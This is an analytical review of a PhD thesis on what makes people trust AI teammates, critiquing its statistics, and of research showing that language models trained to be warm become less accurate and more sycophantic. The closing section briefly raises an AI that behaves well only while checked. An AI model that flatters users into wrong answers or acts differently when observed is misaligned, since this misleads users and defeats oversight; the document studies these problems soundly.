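Bailey's PhD thesis, *Human or machine?* (2025), describes that experiment and reports three new ones on what makes people trust an AI teammate. Bailey thanks the students and staff of "the CDT" in the acknowledgements, which is stronger evidence of a link to the Glasgow centre than there is for the theses on drones and comforting robots. Frank Pollick supervised Bailey, and EPSRC funded the work.

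### One word, several meanings

Before running the experiments, Bailey surveyed 39,628 papers published between 1922 and 2021 that had "trust" or a related word in the title. Psychologists often use "trust" to mean confidence in another person's honesty and goodwill, political scientists use it to mean citizens' confidence in government, and some computer scientists use it to mean that a machine behaves as expected even under attack. A researcher who borrows a questionnaire from another field may therefore measure the wrong thing.

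The survey has this problem itself. One of its six keyword groups comes from mathematics and includes the "trust region method", which solves optimisation problems in small steps that stay where an approximation is accurate. Bailey treats it as research on "trust algorithms", though it has nothing to do with trusting people or machines. Some of the other papers are about legal trusts.

For the experiments, Bailey defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable by accepting an AI's suggestions when they might be wrong. Bailey also co-wrote *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* with Tielman and colleagues.

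### A warm AI and a plain one

All three experiments use the same game. The participant leads a team and has 90 or 120 seconds to name the continent, country and city in a picture from Google's maps. An AI and a human teammate each suggest an answer. Both teammates are fictional, as in other Wizard of Oz studies, and the "human" is right only 30% of the time. After each picture, participants rate their teammates and then see the correct answer, so they can learn who is usually right. Few participants would recognise the places, so they mostly have to decide which teammate to believe.

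The first experiment had 44 participants, nearly all students, in four groups of 11. Two groups worked with a warm AI called Pixie, which introduced itself, said it was keen to be on the team and wrote much like the human teammate. The other two worked with a plain AI that only stated its answer. Each AI was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. Participants also marked who had influenced their decision on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). Bailey uses this rating as an indirect measure of trust.

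| AI teammate | Participants' correct answers | Expected score from always following the AI | AI's influence | Rating of AI's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, 90% reliable | 69% | 90% | 68.8 | 79.0 |
| Warm, 60% reliable | 54% | 60% | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| Plain, 90% reliable | 73% | 90% | 76.8 | 87.2 |
| Plain, 60% reliable | 46% | 60% | 61.5 | 75.0 |

After adjustment for differences between participants, the plain AI had 15.2 points more influence when it was reliable (p = .003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if reliability had no effect). For the warm AI, the difference was only 3.6 points (p = .79). The difference between these two effects was just statistically significant (p = .042), which suggests that a friendly manner makes people less sensitive to the quality of advice. However, the warm AI's answers also followed the way human players reason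 from clues such as road signs and architecture, and those clues may have affected people as much as the warmth did.

Bailey also concludes that people trusted the warm AI more than the plain one when both were unreliable, but the direct comparison shows a difference of only 4 points (p = .73), which is no real evidence for this. The difference in how much participants said they trusted the AI at the end was closer to significance (p = .065), but 22 people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

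The thesis also contradicts itself about its third hypothesis, that people would think the warm AI performed better. Bailey first writes that the ratings confirm this and later that they show the opposite. In fact, participants rated the plain AI higher when both were reliable, and rated the two about equally when both were unreliable. A table comparing the groups' scores also swaps the labels for the warm, unreliable AI and the plain, reliable one, so the plain, reliable AI appears to have led to much worse results than the warm one.

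### Was the trust deserved?

These participants' main mistake was trusting the AI too little, although Bailey warns about trusting it too much. Every group would have done better by always following the AI. When the AI was reliable, the gap was 21 points for the warm version and 17 for the plain one. When it was unreliable, the gap was 6 points for the warm version and 14 for the plain one.

The other adviser was right only 30% of the time, so even the unreliable AI was the better choice for every picture, unless participants could tell which of its answers were wrong. If they could not, and followed the AI for a share *s* of the pictures and the human for the rest, their expected score with the unreliable AI would be 60*s* + 30(1 − *s*) percent. By this formula, users of the plain AI, who scored 46%, would have followed it for about 53% of the pictures, and users of the warm AI, who scored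 54%, for about 80%. The same calculation for the reliable AI, with 90 in place of 60, gives shares of 72% for plain and 65% for warm. These are rough estimates, since some participants must have recognised a few places.

Users of the plain AI lowered their trust when it was unreliable, in line with the idea of calibration, but this probably led them to give fewer correct answers. They scored about 8 points lower than people with the warm, unreliable AI, though this could be chance (p = .11). To decide whether to rely on an AI, people need to know whether it is better than the alternative, and ideally whether it is right this time. The same caution would have helped in a team with a competent human.

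### Emojis

The second experiment took place online with 43 people, three of whom Bailey excluded for failing attention checks. Each participant worked with an AI that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The AI used face emojis for ten pictures, icons such as flags for another ten, and no emojis for the rest, in random order. ChatGPT wrote the AI's answers, and those with emojis had five to seven each.

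Emojis made no significant difference to trust. More surprisingly, neither did reliability. Average trust was about 64 out of 100 for the reliable AI and 65 for the unreliable one, although participants saw the correct answer after every picture. In a longer questionnaire after each set of ten, they even trusted the unreliable AI more. Bailey suggests that they had heard so much about ChatGPT's mistakes that an error-prone AI felt familiar. Even 60% may also have looked good because they could compare the AI only with a human who was usually wrong, although the same was true in the first experiment, where the plain AI's reliability did affect trust.

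Face emojis made the unreliable AI more likeable. Bailey also reports that emojis raised ratings of the reliable AI's performance by 3.5 to 4.4 points, but this may be a mix-up with ratings of the human teammate. The AI's average ratings hardly differ with and without emojis, while the human's differ by about that much, and Bailey's final chapter attributes the effect to the human. The effect on correct answers is also unclear. Bailey gives p = .06, just short of significance, but the accompanying test statistic implies about .005. These results give little support to the abstract's claim that emojis can foster trust.

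### An AI that suits the user

In the third experiment, 31 people first answered questions about whether they preferred teammates who were friendly or formal, and who wrote at length or briefly. One group then worked with an AI that used their preferred style, another with an AI that used the opposite style, and a control group with an AI whose style was chosen at random. Everyone worked on 20 pictures with a reliable AI and 20 with an unreliable one.

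| Group | Trust, reliable AI | Trust, unreliable AI | Correct, reliable AI | Correct, unreliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 73 | 71 | 64% | 53% |
| Mismatched | 64 | 61 | 55% | 46% |
| Control | 75 | 69 | 67% | 51% |

People trusted an AI with a matched style no more than one with a random style. When the AI was reliable, the mismatched group trusted it about 11 points less than the control group, which got a random style, did (p = .04). Bailey concludes that the wrong style does more harm than the right one does good. But a random style suits some people and not others, so if style mattered, the control group's trust should have fallen between that of the other two groups. With about ten people per group, chance may explain why it didn't.

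A more serious problem is that the two groups differed more in their own preferences than in the AI they dealt with. Everyone in the matched group preferred friendly teammates, so they got a friendly AI. Most of the mismatched group preferred formal teammates, so they got a friendly AI too. People who like formality may give lower ratings whichever AI they get. Bailey describes the uneven split in preferences as intentional in one place and as a limitation in another. General attitudes also mattered, since participants who were more inclined to trust machines at the start trusted this AI more (a correlation of 0.55).

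This time people did notice reliability, probably because each person experienced both levels. Even so, when the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 60%, trust fell by only 3 to 6 points. Ratings of the human teammate rose by almost 5 points, though the human's accuracy was as low as before.

The descriptions of the game also conflict. If the AI is right for 90% of the pictures and the human for 30%, both must be right for at least 20%. But Bailey reports that in the second and third experiments the AI and the human gave different answers 95% of the time. Bailey may have counted two correct answers as different when one was more precise, but does not explain this in the thesis.

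Bailey acknowledges that the experiments were short and artificial, that people's trust may change as they get to know a system, and that the available questionnaires were mostly designed for simpler machines. Bailey advises developers to make an AI only as human-like as its reliability justifies, to be open about its limits, to explain its decisions and to adapt its style to the user. The advice about human-like features fits the results of the first experiment. Explanations and openness may well help, but the experiments did not test them. Adapting the style to the user did no better than using a random style.

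### What happens with real chatbots

Bailey could make an AI warmer without changing how often it was right, but that may be difficult with a real language model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same. They retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and compared each with its original version on questions about facts, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

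The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) gives a figure of "up to 30% less accurate", which is far from typical. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

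The evidence that warmth itself causes the mistakes is fairly good. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the models' accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also led to more mistakes, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. The models date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's chatbots.

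Together with Bailey's first experiment, this result is worrying because a warm chatbot may be wrong more often and its users may be less likely to adjust their trust. But no one has shown both effects in the same study. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models' answers but not whether people believed them, and Bailey's participants never used a real AI.

Other experiments with people suggest that a human-like design has a modest effect on trust. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to distinguish enemies from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a robot. They trusted the most human-like virtual robot slightly more than the least human-like one. Whether a robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference.

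People's stated trust in an AI may also differ from how they act. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people imagined getting a new teammate. They considered an AI less trustworthy than a human, but their trusting behaviour did not differ. Leeds University Business School has designed a hiring experiment that measures both. It varies an AI's accuracy and how human-like it is, and records whether people follow its advice and how long they take to decide.

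An AI that shows its level of confidence could help people decide when to follow it. According to Bailey's review, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that a less accurate AI can sometimes be the better teammate if it shows low confidence, because people learn when to overrule it. In earlier work, they found that improving an AI can make the team perform worse if its users have learned where the old version fails and no one tells them what has changed.

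### What this means for AI safety

If we rely on people to supervise AI systems, they have to notice when a system is wrong, and trust research can test whether they do. In Bailey's second experiment, discouragingly, people trusted an AI that got 40% of its answers wrong as much as one that got 10% wrong, even with immediate feedback on every answer. A doctor or an analyst checking a real system may not get that feedback for months, if at all.

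These experiments do not test whether an AI is safe. Reliability counts every mistake equally, although naming the wrong city in a game is harmless and wrong medical advice can kill. Even people whose trust perfectly matches a system's record may be wrong to trust it on an unfamiliar task, or if it behaves well only while someone is checking. Making people trust an AI more therefore does not in itself improve safety.

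Developers need to test the system as well as its users. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, with one exception, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. It was largest when users were sad or mistaken, so developers of friendly chatbots should include such users in their tests.
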